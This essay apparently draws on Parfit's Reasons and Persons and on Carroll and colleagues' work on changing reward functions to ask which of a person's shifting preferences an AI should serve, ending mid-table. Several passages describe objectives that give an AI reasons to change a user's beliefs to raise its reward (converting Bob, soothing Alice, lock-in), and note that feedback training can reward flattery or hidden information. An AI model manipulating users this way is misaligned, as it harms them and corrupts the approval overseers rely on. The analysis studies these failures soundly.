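# Parfit on present and future selves, and which of a person's changing preferences AI should serve

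## Parfit's case against the Self-interest Theory

People's preferences change over their lives, and philosophers have long disagreed about how much weight a person should now give to their past and future preferences. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit argued against the Self-interest Theory, the view that each person has most reason to do whatever makes their own life as a whole go best. He defended a view based on what the person wants or values when they act. Designers of AI systems now face a related problem, because they train these systems to satisfy people's preferences.

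*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) introduces the problem with the example of Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that instruction and order her fast food. The assistant must either override the person now speaking to it or drop an arrangement that Alice made for exactly this moment.

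Now suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than constant encouragement to eat well. It therefore ignores her original wish, and Alice ends up eating badly, content and without guilt. The Alice who gave the first instruction would have been appalled. Carroll and colleagues ask which of a person's preferences, or what combination of them, an AI system should optimise. They doubt that a definitive answer exists, and cite Parfit in support.

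Parfit's theories concern what a person has most reason to do, so they bear directly only on Alice's own choice. Applying them to the assistant requires a further premise about what a helper owes the person it helps. Good friends often don't do what Alice has most reason to do, which is a reason to doubt that the assistant always should. A friend may go along with a foolish choice because it is Alice's to make, or hold her to a promise she now has reason to break. An assistant can also change what Alice wants, and a theory about which of her wants give her reasons does not settle when the assistant may do so.

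### The Self-interest Theory and its rival

According to the Self-interest Theory, which Parfit calls S, each person has one supremely rational ultimate aim: that their own life go as well as possible for them. It follows that nobody can rationally do what they believe will be worse for themselves. Separate theories address what makes a life go well, and Parfit tries to argue against S without choosing between them.

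Hedonists hold that what is best for someone is whatever gives them the most happiness. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is whatever best fulfils the person's desires throughout their life, and a desire can go unfulfilled without the person finding out. A scientist who dies wrongly believing that she solved her great problem has lost a good deal according to desire-fulfilment theorists, but nothing according to hedonists. Objective list theorists think that some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit's examples of good things include knowledge and developing one's abilities, and his examples of bad things include being deceived and losing one's liberty.

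The choice matters in Alice's case. Once the assistant has soothed her, a hedonist would count her pleasure in the food and her peace of mind, and subtract any illness that follows. An objective list theorist could object to the soothing if it misled her, even though she never minds. But all of these theorists, as Parfit describes them, give equal weight to every part of her future. They may discount an illness twenty years away because it is less certain, but not because it is distant.

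The rival view is the Present-aim Theory, or P, which holds that what a person has most reason to do depends on what they want or value when they act. Its Instrumental version holds that people have most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, with stronger desires given more weight. Parfit uses "desire" broadly to include intentions, projects and other aims. No aim is irrational on this version, and Parfit quotes David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratched finger.

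The Deliberative version replaces people's actual desires with the ones they would have, at the time of acting, if they knew the relevant facts and were thinking clearly. Alice might not want the fast food if she had just read her blood tests.

Parfit prefers the Critical Present-aim Theory, or CP, which holds that some desires are irrational even if they survive clear thinking. He imagines a man who cares normally about his pains and pleasures, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain next Wednesday. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or about who will be suffering. Parfit still thinks his preference is irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to prefer the worse of two pains. A believer in CP may also hold that reason requires certain desires, such as concern for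 the needs of others, and may give no weight to desires that people wish they did not have. If Alice orders the food while wishing that she did not crave it, a believer in CP could therefore side with her original instruction without appealing to what she wanted earlier.

P starts from what people want now, which usually includes a great deal about their future, so following P is different from living in the moment. Parfit imagines that he is in agony that will end for good in one minute. He can press a button that stops it at once, but it will then return within a few minutes and go on for fifty years. Someone who cared only about their present state of mind would press the button, but hardly anyone wants to be like that.

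In his first argument against S, Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several other people. He knows the facts and is thinking clearly. If he had chosen to live, he would have felt no lasting remorse and had a life well worth living. His choice is worse for him, so a believer in S must call it irrational. Parfit replies that the desire to save those people is no less rational than the desire that one's own life go well. He thinks the same of an artist's desire to produce a masterpiece or a scientist's desire to make a fundamental discovery. A defender of S can still insist that concern for oneself is supremely rational and ought to govern everything else. Parfit admits he cannot prove this wrong.

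The defender can also reply that the force of a reason extends over time. On this view, Alice will have reasons next year to fulfil the desires she has then, so she already has those reasons now and cannot rationally act on today's desires alone. Much of what Parfit says about time answers this reply.

### Why the middle position is exposed

Parfit bases his answer on a comparison by the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick. Sidgwick wrote that if an egoist may ask why he should give up his own happiness for someone else's greater happiness, it is fair to ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure now for a greater one later. The theories differ on these two questions, the first about persons and the second about times, as follows.

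| Theory | Between persons | Between times |
|---|---|---|
| Morality | Neutral | Neutral |
| Self-interest Theory (S) | Relative | Neutral |
| Present-aim Theory (P) | Relative | Relative |

"Morality" here means an impartial morality like Sidgwick's, on which everyone's happiness counts equally. Ordinary morality is not neutral between persons, since it holds that parents owe more to their own children than to other people's.

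The Self-interest Theory (S) is open to attack from two sides because it lets reasons depend on who a person is but not on when she is deciding. If an impartial moralist asks a defender of S why her own interests should count for more than a stranger's, she will say that something can be a reason for her without being a reason for anyone else. A believer in the Present-aim Theory (P) can adapt that answer. A person deciding what to do is asking what to do now, so something can be a reason for her now without being a reason for her at other times. If the defender of S replies that timing alone cannot matter to reason, the moralist can again ask why it should matter who the person is. Thomas Nagel once argued that reasons must hold for everyone, and if that argument works, it defeats both S and P.

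Parfit tests this by comparing claims about "I" with claims about "now". Anyone who accepts "I can rationally ignore desires that are not mine" should, he thinks, also accept that they can now rationally ignore desires that are not theirs now. A defender of S needs to say that she can ignore other people's desires, but she cannot say the same about her own future desires without giving up S.

An obvious disanalogy is that every later time in Alice's life will at some point be "now" for her, whereas no other person will ever be her. Parfit has an imaginary opponent raise this objection when he discusses the bias toward the near (caring more about the nearer future simply because it is nearer), and he concedes that it has some force. Other philosophers have been less willing to concede this. In *Reasons without Persons*, Hedden defends an account of rationality on which Alice today and Alice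 next year are related much as two separate agents are.

Nagel also objected that someone who follows the Instrumental version of P may have good reason to lay traps for their own future self. Alice's first instruction is such a trap, since it is meant to defeat what she will later want. On P, it can be rational for her to set the trap and rational for her later to try to escape it. Parfit accepts this, but replies that on S one person can likewise rationally do what another can rationally undo, and defenders of S do not regard this as a refutation. That seems a fair defence of P, but it gives little help to whoever designs the assistant, which has to side with either the earlier or the later Alice.

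### Desires that a person has lost

A narrower argument, about past desires, applies to S only when S is combined with the desire-fulfilment theory. Hedonists can ignore it because nobody can improve experiences that are already over. But people can sometimes fulfil a desire they no longer have, and the argument is about whether they have any reason to.

Often a desire clearly no longer matters once the person has lost it. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants this only if she still feels like swimming by then, and if she doesn't, nothing is lost. Parfit describes such desires as conditional on their own persistence. Many desires are not conditional in this way. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire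 will fade. His desire for her success is not conditional on his continuing to care about it.

Parfit then gives an example from his own life. Between the ages of 7 and 24, he wanted most of all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. He later lost this desire, though he had not decided that poetry was less important or less worthwhile than he had thought.

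If it makes no difference when a person has a desire, Parfit's past desire to write poems still counts, and it was his strongest desire for seventeen years. He therefore has a strong reason to write poems now, even though he no longer wants to, and he expects most people to find this hard to believe. Defenders of the Self-interest Theory can avoid this result by allowing people to ignore their past desires, but they then give up the claim that timing is irrelevant. They still want Alice to give what she will want at sixty the same weight as what she wants today, so they need to explain why she may ignore her past desires but not her future ones.

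In another of Parfit's examples, where more is at stake, a man works for fifty years to save Venice and pays regularly into a fund for the purpose. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If strong desires count for more the longer they last, his old desire may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be irrational for him to stop paying.

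A defender of S might naturally say that the future is different because the person will be there to enjoy getting what they want, or to be unhappy at not getting it. This reply brings her close to hedonism, because it makes the felt satisfaction matter much more than the fulfilment of the desire.

Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's example of the poet into a harder case. Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would dislike being a poet once he became one.

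### Values that a person expects to lose

Coming to reject something is different from losing a taste for it. Nagel describes a young man who now values sex, spontaneity, frequent risks and strong emotions, and who believes that in twenty years he will value security, status, wealth and tranquillity. Under S, if fulfilling his desires is what makes his life go well, he has to plan equally for both sets of values. He may discount the later ones for the chance that he will never hold them, but not because he thinks them contemptible. So he ought to hesitate before signing a petition that could embarrass his more conservative middle-aged self.

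Parfit thinks that the young man could do this only by treating his values as if they were mere preferences, like a liking for cold showers. But the young man thinks that one way of living is worthwhile and the other is not. Parfit compares such values to beliefs. People can say that something is true even though they used not to believe it or may one day stop believing it, but they cannot honestly say that it is true and that they do not now believe it. He concludes that giving the same weight to what one thinks justified and what one thinks worthless is clearly irrational, and may not even be logically possible.

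One objection is that the young man may expect to grow wiser. Parfit replies that if he can already predict a particular change in his views, and already thinks it an improvement, he has in effect changed his mind. Another objection is that the young man may be arrogant to trust his present judgement so much. Parfit says that he can himself be drawn in both directions on this. But if the young man should doubt himself, he should listen to everyone who is as likely to be right as he is, and he has no special reason to pick out his own older self. This supports neutrality between persons, which does not help S.

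In these cases, people lose their desires in different ways. A person changes their mind when they revise a judgement about what is worth wanting, and they can then rationally ignore the desire that rested on the old judgement. In a mere loss of desire, the person stops wanting something but still judges it worth wanting, as Parfit did with poetry. A corruption is a change of mind for the worse. Parfit mentions poets who choose worse and worse poems for successive editions of their selected works. People who assume they are becoming less wise should give more weight to what they used to value.

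These distinctions partly help with Alice's case. If her doctor has told her that the diet was useless, she has changed her mind and her old instruction has lost its basis. If she still agrees that her health matters but no longer cares much about it, the change is a mere loss, and she is in roughly the position of the man who no longer wants to write poems. If the assistant talked her out of her worries, many people would call that a corruption, but Alice would say that she had finally relaxed. Calling a change a corruption requires some standard of better and worse judgement. Parfit can leave each person to apply the standard they hold when they act, but the assistant can't settle the matter this way, because earlier and later Alice hold different standards and the assistant may have produced one of them.

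### How much the arguments establish

Robert Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees with Parfit that S is wrong. He finds the simple first argument convincing, although it only appeals to intuition and, as he notes, Parfit later said it "hardly deserves the name" of argument. He finds the arguments about time much less persuasive. People who find S plausible already think that it matters whose life is affected but not when in that life things happen, and Adams does not see why they need a further argument for treating the two differently. Parfit gives pain a rational importance that he would not give to, say, the smell of eucalyptus, and he thinks this is obvious and offers no argument for it. Believers in S can say the same about their own distinction, which leaves both sides relying on intuition.

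This looks like a good objection to the demand that "I" and "now" should get the same treatment. It is weaker against the case of the poet, where the defender of S says that timing is irrelevant and then treats some times differently from others. She can still reply that past desires obviously don't count and future ones obviously do. Her theory is then consistent, but she has lost the general principle she offered in support of it. The objection probably has the least force against the case of Nagel's young man, since the problem there lies in what it is to hold a value at all, and would exist even if nobody had compared times with persons. But a hedonist can avoid that problem too, because for her the older man's happiness counts, whatever the younger man thinks of respectability.

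Rejecting S leaves open which theory should replace it. In *Parfit's P*, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (1997) describe P as a class of theories, not a single theory, and observe that Parfit rejects some versions of CP but leaves several others open. Parfit himself makes a stronger claim, that every possible theory about rationality is a version of CP. CP coincides with S if we add the claim that concern for one's own interests is supremely rational, and with the Instrumental version if we add instead that no desire is ever irrational or rationally required. Parfit counts this as a strength, because restating theories in this form makes their assumptions clearer. It also means that nobody could build an assistant to "follow CP" without first deciding which desires are irrational and which are rationally required.

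Parfit believes the bolder of two possible conclusions, that everyone should reject S. He thinks that if people's desires and values are not irrational, and they know that fulfilling them will be worse for themselves, it is irrational for them to follow their self-interest instead. But he allows that his arguments may show only that S cannot defeat P. In that case, a person could rationally follow either theory where the two conflict. Parfit regards even this as a defeat for S in practice, because its defenders would have to give up their claim that acting against one's own interests is always irrational.

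Neither conclusion makes it rational to neglect the future. Someone who accepts CP can add that reason requires everyone to care equally about all the parts of their own life, as long as this doesn't have to be their dominant concern. Alice would then have to give full weight to next year's illness, but she could still care more about something else.

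## Serving the preferences held at one chosen time

An assistant that serves Alice for years needs a standard for judging what it does for her. The simplest proposal is to use the preferences she holds at one chosen time, which could be when she set up the assistant, now, as she speaks to it, or at the end, when she looks back. Carroll and colleagues define each option precisely and work out what an AI would do if it followed that option perfectly.

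### A model in which the person can change

They start from a standard tool in AI research, the Markov decision process (MDP), which models an agent that decides one step at a time. At each step the world is in some state s, the AI takes an action a, and the world moves to a next state s′ with a probability that depends on s and a. A reward function R(s, a, s′) gives that step a number. The AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward over H steps.

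An MDP has only one reward function, so it cannot represent a person who comes to judge the same action differently. The Dynamic Reward MDP, or DR-MDP, adds the person's cognitive state θ, which covers everything about them at a moment that affects how they evaluate the AI's actions. That includes moods and beliefs as well as preferences. A DR-MDP has five parts, ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩:

- S is the set of states of the world.
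- Θ is the set of cognitive states the person could come to have.
- A is the set of actions open to the AI.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ after action a.
- R_θ is a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Because T depends on a, the AI's actions can change the person as well as the world.

Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who wants the AI never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he should one day come to believe them. If the AI shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants it always to show him more. The original Bob scores each such step at −100, and the converted Bob scores it at 100. Carroll and colleagues call such a case normatively ambiguous, meaning that no single policy is best by every reward function the person could come to have. If the description of the world included θ, the AI would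 know which Bob it was dealing with, but it still wouldn't know whose scores to count.

The same mathematical structure describes Bob's conversion and an AI personal trainer whose nudges turn a tired client into an energetic one who is glad of them. Ignoring the converted Bob because the AI produced him would therefore mean ignoring the energetic client too. The numbers alone don't determine which self the AI should serve, so its designers have to choose, and each choice gives the AI a different objective.

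### The earlier self

Under the initial-reward objective, the AI maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θ₀(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1,

where θ₀ is the person's cognitive state at the start. The person may change later, but the scoring never does. An assistant with this objective would hold Alice to her first instruction and refuse to order the fast food.

The best argument for serving the preferences a person held at one chosen time is that people sometimes want to commit themselves. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit vast estates in several years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever changes his mind. He tells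 her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he loses them, asks her to consent to revoking the document, and releases her from her promise.

Most people think that someone of sound mind can always cancel a promise made to them, and the wife may think so too. Parfit compares a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders a retreat, they should retreat. The principle doesn't hold when something clouds a person's judgement, as when a smoker begs for cigarettes from a friend who has promised never to supply them. But the Russian is thinking clearly, so his wife can consider herself bound only if she believes that, in some sense, she made her promise to someone else, the young man she married, who no longer exists and so cannot release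 her from it.

Parfit finds this a natural way to think. He holds that the psychological connections between the stages of a life can weaken, so talk of "successive selves" can express something true. He also admits that there are no fixed criteria for when a new self begins, so people can use such talk insincerely.

If Alice asks for fast food because of a craving she would disown an hour later, the assistant can treat her like the smoker. If she has calmly decided that she would rather enjoy her food, she is more like the general, and the assistant should follow her new instruction. The wife's reason for refusing would apply only if Alice had changed so deeply that she was in some sense a different self, and a new attitude to food is hardly that deep a change.

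The Russian example is probably also persuasive partly because giving the land away would help the peasants. Suppose instead that a young landowner makes his wife promise never to let him give the land away, and he becomes a socialist at forty. Her commitment to the young man would be just as strong, but many people would want her to break it.

Even if the Russian's wife is right to refuse, this supports much less than the initial-reward objective requires. She made one promise, at his request, and she keeps it by withholding her consent. An AI maximising initial reward would act on everything the person valued at the start, whether or not they wanted to bind themselves. It could also pursue those values by influencing the person's mind, which the wife does not do.

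One result is what Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in, in which an AI unnaturally keeps someone in their initial cognitive state. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the AI's best policy is to keep showing him conspiracy theories, and to convert him back if he stops believing them. Asking him again from time to time what he wants may not help, because if the AI has kept him a believer, he will ask for more conspiracy theories.

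They describe a milder case in a cooperative cooking game. A player at first cares only about the score and delivering plates of soup, but each onion she puts in a pot moves her halfway towards caring about onions instead of plates. An AI partner that maximised her initial reward could have reason to keep her away from the onions, even when adding one would raise the score, in case she came to care about adding them.

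An AI that disregards later selves may also change them for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues call the writer's curse, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and an AI maximising his initial reward pushes him to become one. Living as a poet makes him hate it, and he now rates each further step at −10. The AI keeps encouraging him anyway, because his new ratings don't count. The −10 is only an illustration, and in similar cases the later self could be arbitrarily unhappy.

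They adapted the example from Parfit's account of his own lost wish to be a poet. Parfit had lost interest in poetry, so his case casts doubt on whether past desires should count. Derek still has his ambition when the AI steps in, and the AI destroys it by fulfilling it, which shows a danger in acting on present desires.

Derek wants to be a poet even if it will not make him happy. On Parfit's view of such ambitions, starting need not be irrational. An AI that keeps pushing him after he wants to stop is much harder to defend.

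### The current self

Carroll and colleagues describe the Present-aim Theory (P) as "broadly equivalent" to their initial-reward objective, and add in a footnote that this may require re-planning. Re-planning matters a great deal because, on P, Derek's old ambition gives him no reason to continue once he hates being a poet. Without re-planning, the initial-reward objective still evaluates every later step by that ambition, so it is sure to agree with P only at the start.

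An AI that re-plans chooses, at each time t, the action that begins the best plan for the next H steps according to the person's reward function at t. It maximises the expected value of

Σ R_θₜ(sₖ, aₖ, sₖ₊₁), summed from k = t to k = t + H − 1.

The AI takes only the first step of this plan, then checks the person's cognitive state again and makes a new plan. This is much closer to P, because it consults the aims the person has at the time, including their aims for the future. In the writer's curse, the AI still pushes the ambitious Derek into poetry, but it stops once he is unhappy.

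Even so, it matches only the Instrumental version of P, which Parfit considers the least plausible. The AI would act on any cravings and false beliefs in the cognitive state, whereas the Deliberative and Critical versions can correct for them.

P can also support initial reward without re-planning, because it allows Alice to arrange in advance for her later wishes to be thwarted. On the day she sets up the assistant, she has most reason to want one that keeps to the aims she has that day, unless one of them is that her later wishes should count. But when she asks for fast food a month later, she has most reason to want an assistant that re-plans.

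Parfit concedes that the Present-aim Theory (P) can defeat itself over time, and gives his own untidiness as an example. At any moment he best achieves his present aims by not wasting energy on being tidy, but because he is never tidy, he achieves less at each later time. He replies that P is about what people have reason to do at each time, and that at each time he is still doing what best achieves his aims. The Self-interest Theory has a similar problem between people, since everyone can end up worse off if each person does what is best for themselves. Parfit thinks that neither objection refutes the theory it is aimed at, though he grants that both have some force.

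Derek's case shows how badly this could go with an AI. Carroll and colleagues' solutions imply that Derek's ambition returns after the encouragement stops. A re-planning AI would then push him into poetry again, and he would alternate between longing for a poet's life and hating it, while the AI served his current preferences at every step. Parfit's reply does not help a designer, because a designer has to choose one policy for the whole period. Parfit says something similar about S. If people were choosing a code of conduct to teach in schools, S would require them to vote against teaching S.

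Autonomy may be a better reason to serve the current self. Parfit says present desires should get no extra weight in deciding what would be best for someone. But he allows that it may be wrong to override those desires and force the person to do what is best for them, because this infringes their autonomy. On this view, the assistant should order Alice's fast food because the decision is hers, even if the meal is bad for her. This argument does not depend on P. It is weaker when the assistant only declines to help, because Alice can still order the food herself and she also exercised her autonomy in giving the first instruction.

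OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026) asks the company's models to serve what people value, within limits the company sets, and to treat instructions as ordinarily the clearest signal of what people value. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the models should also draw on past conversations and memories to understand what people prefer. Alice's old request could therefore count as evidence alongside her new one.

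### The later self

The final-reward objective scores every step by θ_H, the cognitive state in which the person ends up:

Σ R_θ_H(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

The case for serving a person's final preferences is that people often learn more and refine what they want over time, so their last judgement may be their best. The tired client who dislikes the trainer's nudges at first may later be grateful for them. The table compares the best policies in three of the examples from Carroll and colleagues. In Bob's example, he starts out opposed to conspiracy theories.

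| Objective | Bob | Derek | Trainer's tired client |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial reward | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry and keep pushing | Leave the client alone |
| Initial reward with re-planning | Leave him alone | Push him when he is ambitious, stop when he is unhappy | Leave the client alone |
| Final reward | Convert him | Push him until the last step, then stop | Nudge the client |

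Final reward looks most attractive in the trainer example, though Carroll and colleagues mark even that result as hard to assess. In Derek's case, the AI stops at the last step so that his ambition returns in time for the final judgement, and he then approves of a life he hated while living it.

Hindsight can mislead even when nobody has interfered with it. Defenders of the self-interest theory (S) sometimes argue that it is irrational to do what one knows one will regret. Parfit replies by imagining that he once borrowed a large sum to help some people in great distress, knowing he would have to work for years in a profession he detests to repay it. He has since met a second group in equal distress. He does not think they have a stronger claim, but he is now more vividly aware of their suffering and most wants to help them. He cannot borrow again, so he regrets the loan. His regret reflects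 what he wants now and does not show that the loan was irrational given what he wanted then.

Regret matters more when it rests on new information. If Alice later regrets the fast food because she has seen her blood tests, she has learned something about her earlier choice. But an assistant with the results could have told her before she ordered, without deferring to her later self on everything else.

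Later selves can also disagree with one another. Parfit describes a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future and postpones pains even when this makes them worse. He is glad of this soon afterwards but regrets it much later, when the pain arrives. Under final reward, only the self that exists at step H counts, and the designer may have chosen H for reasons unrelated to Proximus.

The most serious objection is that the AI can create the approval it aims for. Once it has converted Bob, the new Bob scores every step, including the one that converted him, so the original Bob's −100 is never counted. By this standard, converting him is the best policy even if the AI can act for only one step, and an assistant that soothed Alice into eating badly without guilt would have served her well.

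In 2024, Carroll and colleagues likened the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback to final reward. Annotators read complete responses before choosing the one they prefer, so they judge each response in the state of mind it has left them in. This can reward a model for flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is loose. It treats each token (a word or part of a word) as a step that can influence the annotator, and it assumes that annotators return to the same state of mind before reading each response. If a whole reply counts as one step, the training looks more like maximising the reward for the next reply alone. The annotators are also usually not the people who will use the chatbot, so the training rewards someone else's approval.

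Developers have since added much more training on problems that a program can check, such as mathematics and coding, where no person's final judgement sets the reward. The comparison still applies to training that uses people's ratings of finished answers. It would fit even better if a chatbot learned from users' ratings of whole conversations, because it would have many turns in which to change the rater's mind.

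## Serving the person's whole life

An assistant that is guided only by Alice's preferences at one moment may sacrifice the rest of her life to satisfy them. It could instead give weight to every moment of her life, as Alice should do according to the Self-interest Theory (S). This approach looks most attractive when people are impatient and make choices that leave them worse off overall.

### Impatience

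Suppose Alice can have a reward worth 10 units in May or one worth 15 units in June, and she divides the value of each by one plus the number of months she has to wait. In March, the May reward is worth 3.33 to her and the June reward 3.75, so she plans to wait for June. In April, both are worth 5. In May, the smaller reward is worth 10 and the larger one 7.5, so she takes the smaller. Her preference has changed only because the date has, since she has learned nothing new about either reward.

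Parfit thinks that people with a bias toward the near usually discount the nearer part of the future more steeply than the further part, so they break their resolutions. In his example, he decides that in five minutes he will wrench the plaster off his leg, but when the moment comes he eases it off hair by hair.

A constant discount rate would not have this effect. If Alice took off 20% for every month of delay, she would value the June reward at 7.68 and the smaller one at 6.40 in March, and at 12 and 10 in May. The ratio between the two values never changes, so neither does her preference. Parfit notes that someone like this may wrongly believe that they have no discount rate. A consistent person can still favour the near future. At 40% a month, Alice would choose the smaller reward every time.

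When Alice's preference reverses, an assistant that re-plans for her current self would help her wait in March and then help her give up in May. An assistant that served her life as a whole would stick to waiting until June, and Alice would object only when May was close.

Plato thought that people favour the near future because they imagine distant pleasures and pains less vividly, which would make the bias a mistake that clear thinking would remove. Parfit doubts this and proposes a test. A volunteer must decide whether to accept a certain pain for the sake of a certain pleasure. He will then take a pill that makes him forget his decision, so he can ignore the effects of dread and anticipation. He imagines both experiences as vividly as he can, and only then learns when they would happen. Parfit expects that the volunteer might refuse if the pain came now and the pleasure in a year, but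 accept if the order were reversed. Nobody seems to have run this experiment, but the prediction is believable. If it is right, some people favour the near future even when they imagine distant experiences as vividly as near ones.

### Proximus's defence

Parfit's Proximus postpones pains even when this makes them worse. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and does not want to lose his bias towards the near future. Parfit makes the best case he can for Proximus, because a defender of the self-interest theory (S) has to show that favouring the near future is less rational than favouring oneself.

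The obvious criticism of Proximus is that a later pain is no less painful when it comes. Parfit calls this an excellent argument, but he thinks a defender of S cannot use it, because another person's pain is no less painful either, and S lets people care less about it. The defender may answer that another person's pain won't hurt *her*. That is true, but it shows only that a difference between persons is not a difference between times. It gives no reason why the first should matter and the second shouldn't.

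She could say instead that timing plainly doesn't matter and that no argument is needed. Parfit tests this with a case he calls My Past or Future Operations. He imagines waking up in hospital, where he has come for an operation that surgeons must perform without anaesthetic. Afterwards they give patients a drug that makes them forget the operation. The nurse knows that he either had a ten-hour operation yesterday or will have a one-hour operation later today, but can't remember which.

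He strongly hopes he had the ten hours. Most people would hope for the same, and few would call this irrational, although it means hoping for a life with nine more hours of agony. The example also works without the drug. If he remembered some pain but not how much, he would rather have had five hours yesterday than two hours yesterday with another hour still to come.

If the defender of S accepts this preference, she can no longer say that timing never matters. She might say that people sensibly care less about the past because they cannot affect it. Parfit replies that a prisoner who knows he will be tortured this afternoon may be unable to affect that either, yet it troubles him more than it would if it were over. In his 1983 lecture *Rationality and Time*, Parfit adds an example from his own life. The worst suffering he could remember had lasted three days in 1979, and thinking about it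 did not distress him at all.

The operations case seriously weakens the general principle that timing is irrelevant, but it gives less support to Proximus. Someone can think that past pain matters less because it is over, and that all future pain matters equally because the person still has to go through it. This fits the reply, which Parfit takes seriously, that every later time will be a "now" for Proximus, including the time when he feels the pain he postponed.

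Even if this reply shows that Proximus is irrational, it does not establish S, because he can also be irrational under the Critical Present-aim Theory (CP), which can require equal concern for one's whole future. Establishing S also requires showing that this concern must come before everything else.

Later in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit argues that because the psychological connections within a life weaken over time, it can be rational to care less about oneself in forty years than about oneself tomorrow. So great imprudence is not always irrational, even under CP, and Parfit suggests that we should criticize it as immoral instead. A boy who starts smoking, hardly caring that it may give him a painful death fifty years later, treats his older self rather like a stranger. Parfit thinks it is wrong to impose such a risk on anyone, including one's own future self.

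This would strengthen the case for an assistant that refuses to help Alice harm herself. But Parfit adds that the usual objections to paternalism remain as strong as before: it is better for people to learn from their own mistakes, and harder for others to know that these are mistakes.

### Adding up the moments

To serve a whole life, an AI needs some way to combine its moments. The simplest method is what Carroll and colleagues call real-time reward, which scores each step by the cognitive state the person is in at that step and adds up the scores:

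Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1.

This objective gives earlier steps no extra weight for coming sooner. It evaluates each step by the reward function the person has at that time, whereas an AI that re-plans for the current self evaluates future steps by today's reward function. Recommender systems that learn by trial and error to maximise clicks and other signs of engagement over time come close to this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind when they make it.

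Real-time reward suits a hedonist version of S fairly well, since each hour's happiness can be counted in that hour. But it suits a desire-fulfilment version much less well, because people also have desires about other times. For instance, after Bob's conversion, the sum does not count his earlier wish never to see conspiracy theories.

The method gives a good answer in the case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life. Each step of that life would lower the AI's score, so the AI leaves him alone. In Bob's case the method goes badly wrong. The original Bob gives −100 to his conversion and 10 to each step at which the AI does nothing, while the converted Bob gives 100 to each step after the conversion. Over two steps, leaving him alone scores 20 and converting him scores 0. Over three steps, the scores are 30 and 100, and over ten they are 100 and 800. So if the AI plans at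 least three steps ahead, it converts him.

Unlike final reward, real-time reward counts the original Bob's objection, but only once, and the converted Bob's later scores outweigh it. A defender of adding up the scores could say that if Bob minds so much, his −100 is too small and should grow with the number of steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues reply that the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and the contest would never end. They also point out that adding the scores assumes that different selves use a common scale, which philosophers dispute.

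Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, their Theorem 1, for cases where a person has two possible cognitive states and the AI can irreversibly move them from the first to the second. Suppose the AI can earn a higher long-run average reward per step from the changed person than from the unchanged one. Then, if it plans far enough ahead, every best policy under real-time reward changes the person. The change may reduce reward at first, but that loss happens only once, and a steady gain eventually exceeds it. The theorem does not strictly cover Bob, because he changes back when the AI stops, but the same arithmetic applies to him.

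The theorem requires only that the new preferences be easier to reward, so it holds whether the change is good or bad for the person. In the cooking game, each soup takes three onions but only one plate, so a player who enjoys adding onions can collect more reward than one who enjoys delivering plates. An AI partner could therefore increase the reward of a player who enjoys delivering plates by blocking them until she gives up and learns to enjoy adding onions.

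This incentive grows as the AI looks further ahead, so one response is to make it look only one step ahead, which Carroll and colleagues call myopic reward. This protects the original Bob, because the first step of his conversion loses 100 and the AI ignores the later gains. But suppose a recommender system can show a user either real news or clickbait. The clickbait earns more at once, then leaves the user disillusioned and less satisfied with everything the system shows. A myopic system always chooses the clickbait for a user who isn't yet disillusioned, disregarding the user's future much as an extreme Proximus would disregard his own.

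A system with a longer horizon would account for the later harm from clickbait and show real news, at least until its last step, when it would have no later reward to lose. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A myopic system is also less useful, since it cannot plan a course of lessons whose benefit comes only at the end. But a designer cannot remove the problem by choosing the right horizon, because a longer one that accounts for the later harms of influencing a person also counts the later rewards of doing so.

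### Giving selves different weights

A designer could still count every self but give some more weight than others. Pettigrew (2018) begins *Choosing for Changing Selves* by describing how he had struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt a child. He had seen friends become parents and come to value time with their children above time with their friends, and he thought his values might change in the same way. He asks whether he should decide by his present values, his future ones or some mixture.

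Pettigrew proposes that the person choose the option with the highest weighted average utility across their selves. Each self gives every option a utility, a number for how much that self values it, and some selves get more weight than others. In one of his examples, Fernando can sign an irreversible agreement to give a tenth of his pension to charity. He wants to do this now, but knows that after he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children.

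Suppose that signing is worth 8 to Fernando's present self and 2 to his retired self, and that not signing is worth 3 and 9. These two sets of weights give opposite answers:

| Weights (present self, retired self) | Signing | Not signing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.3 | 6.2 | 4.8 |
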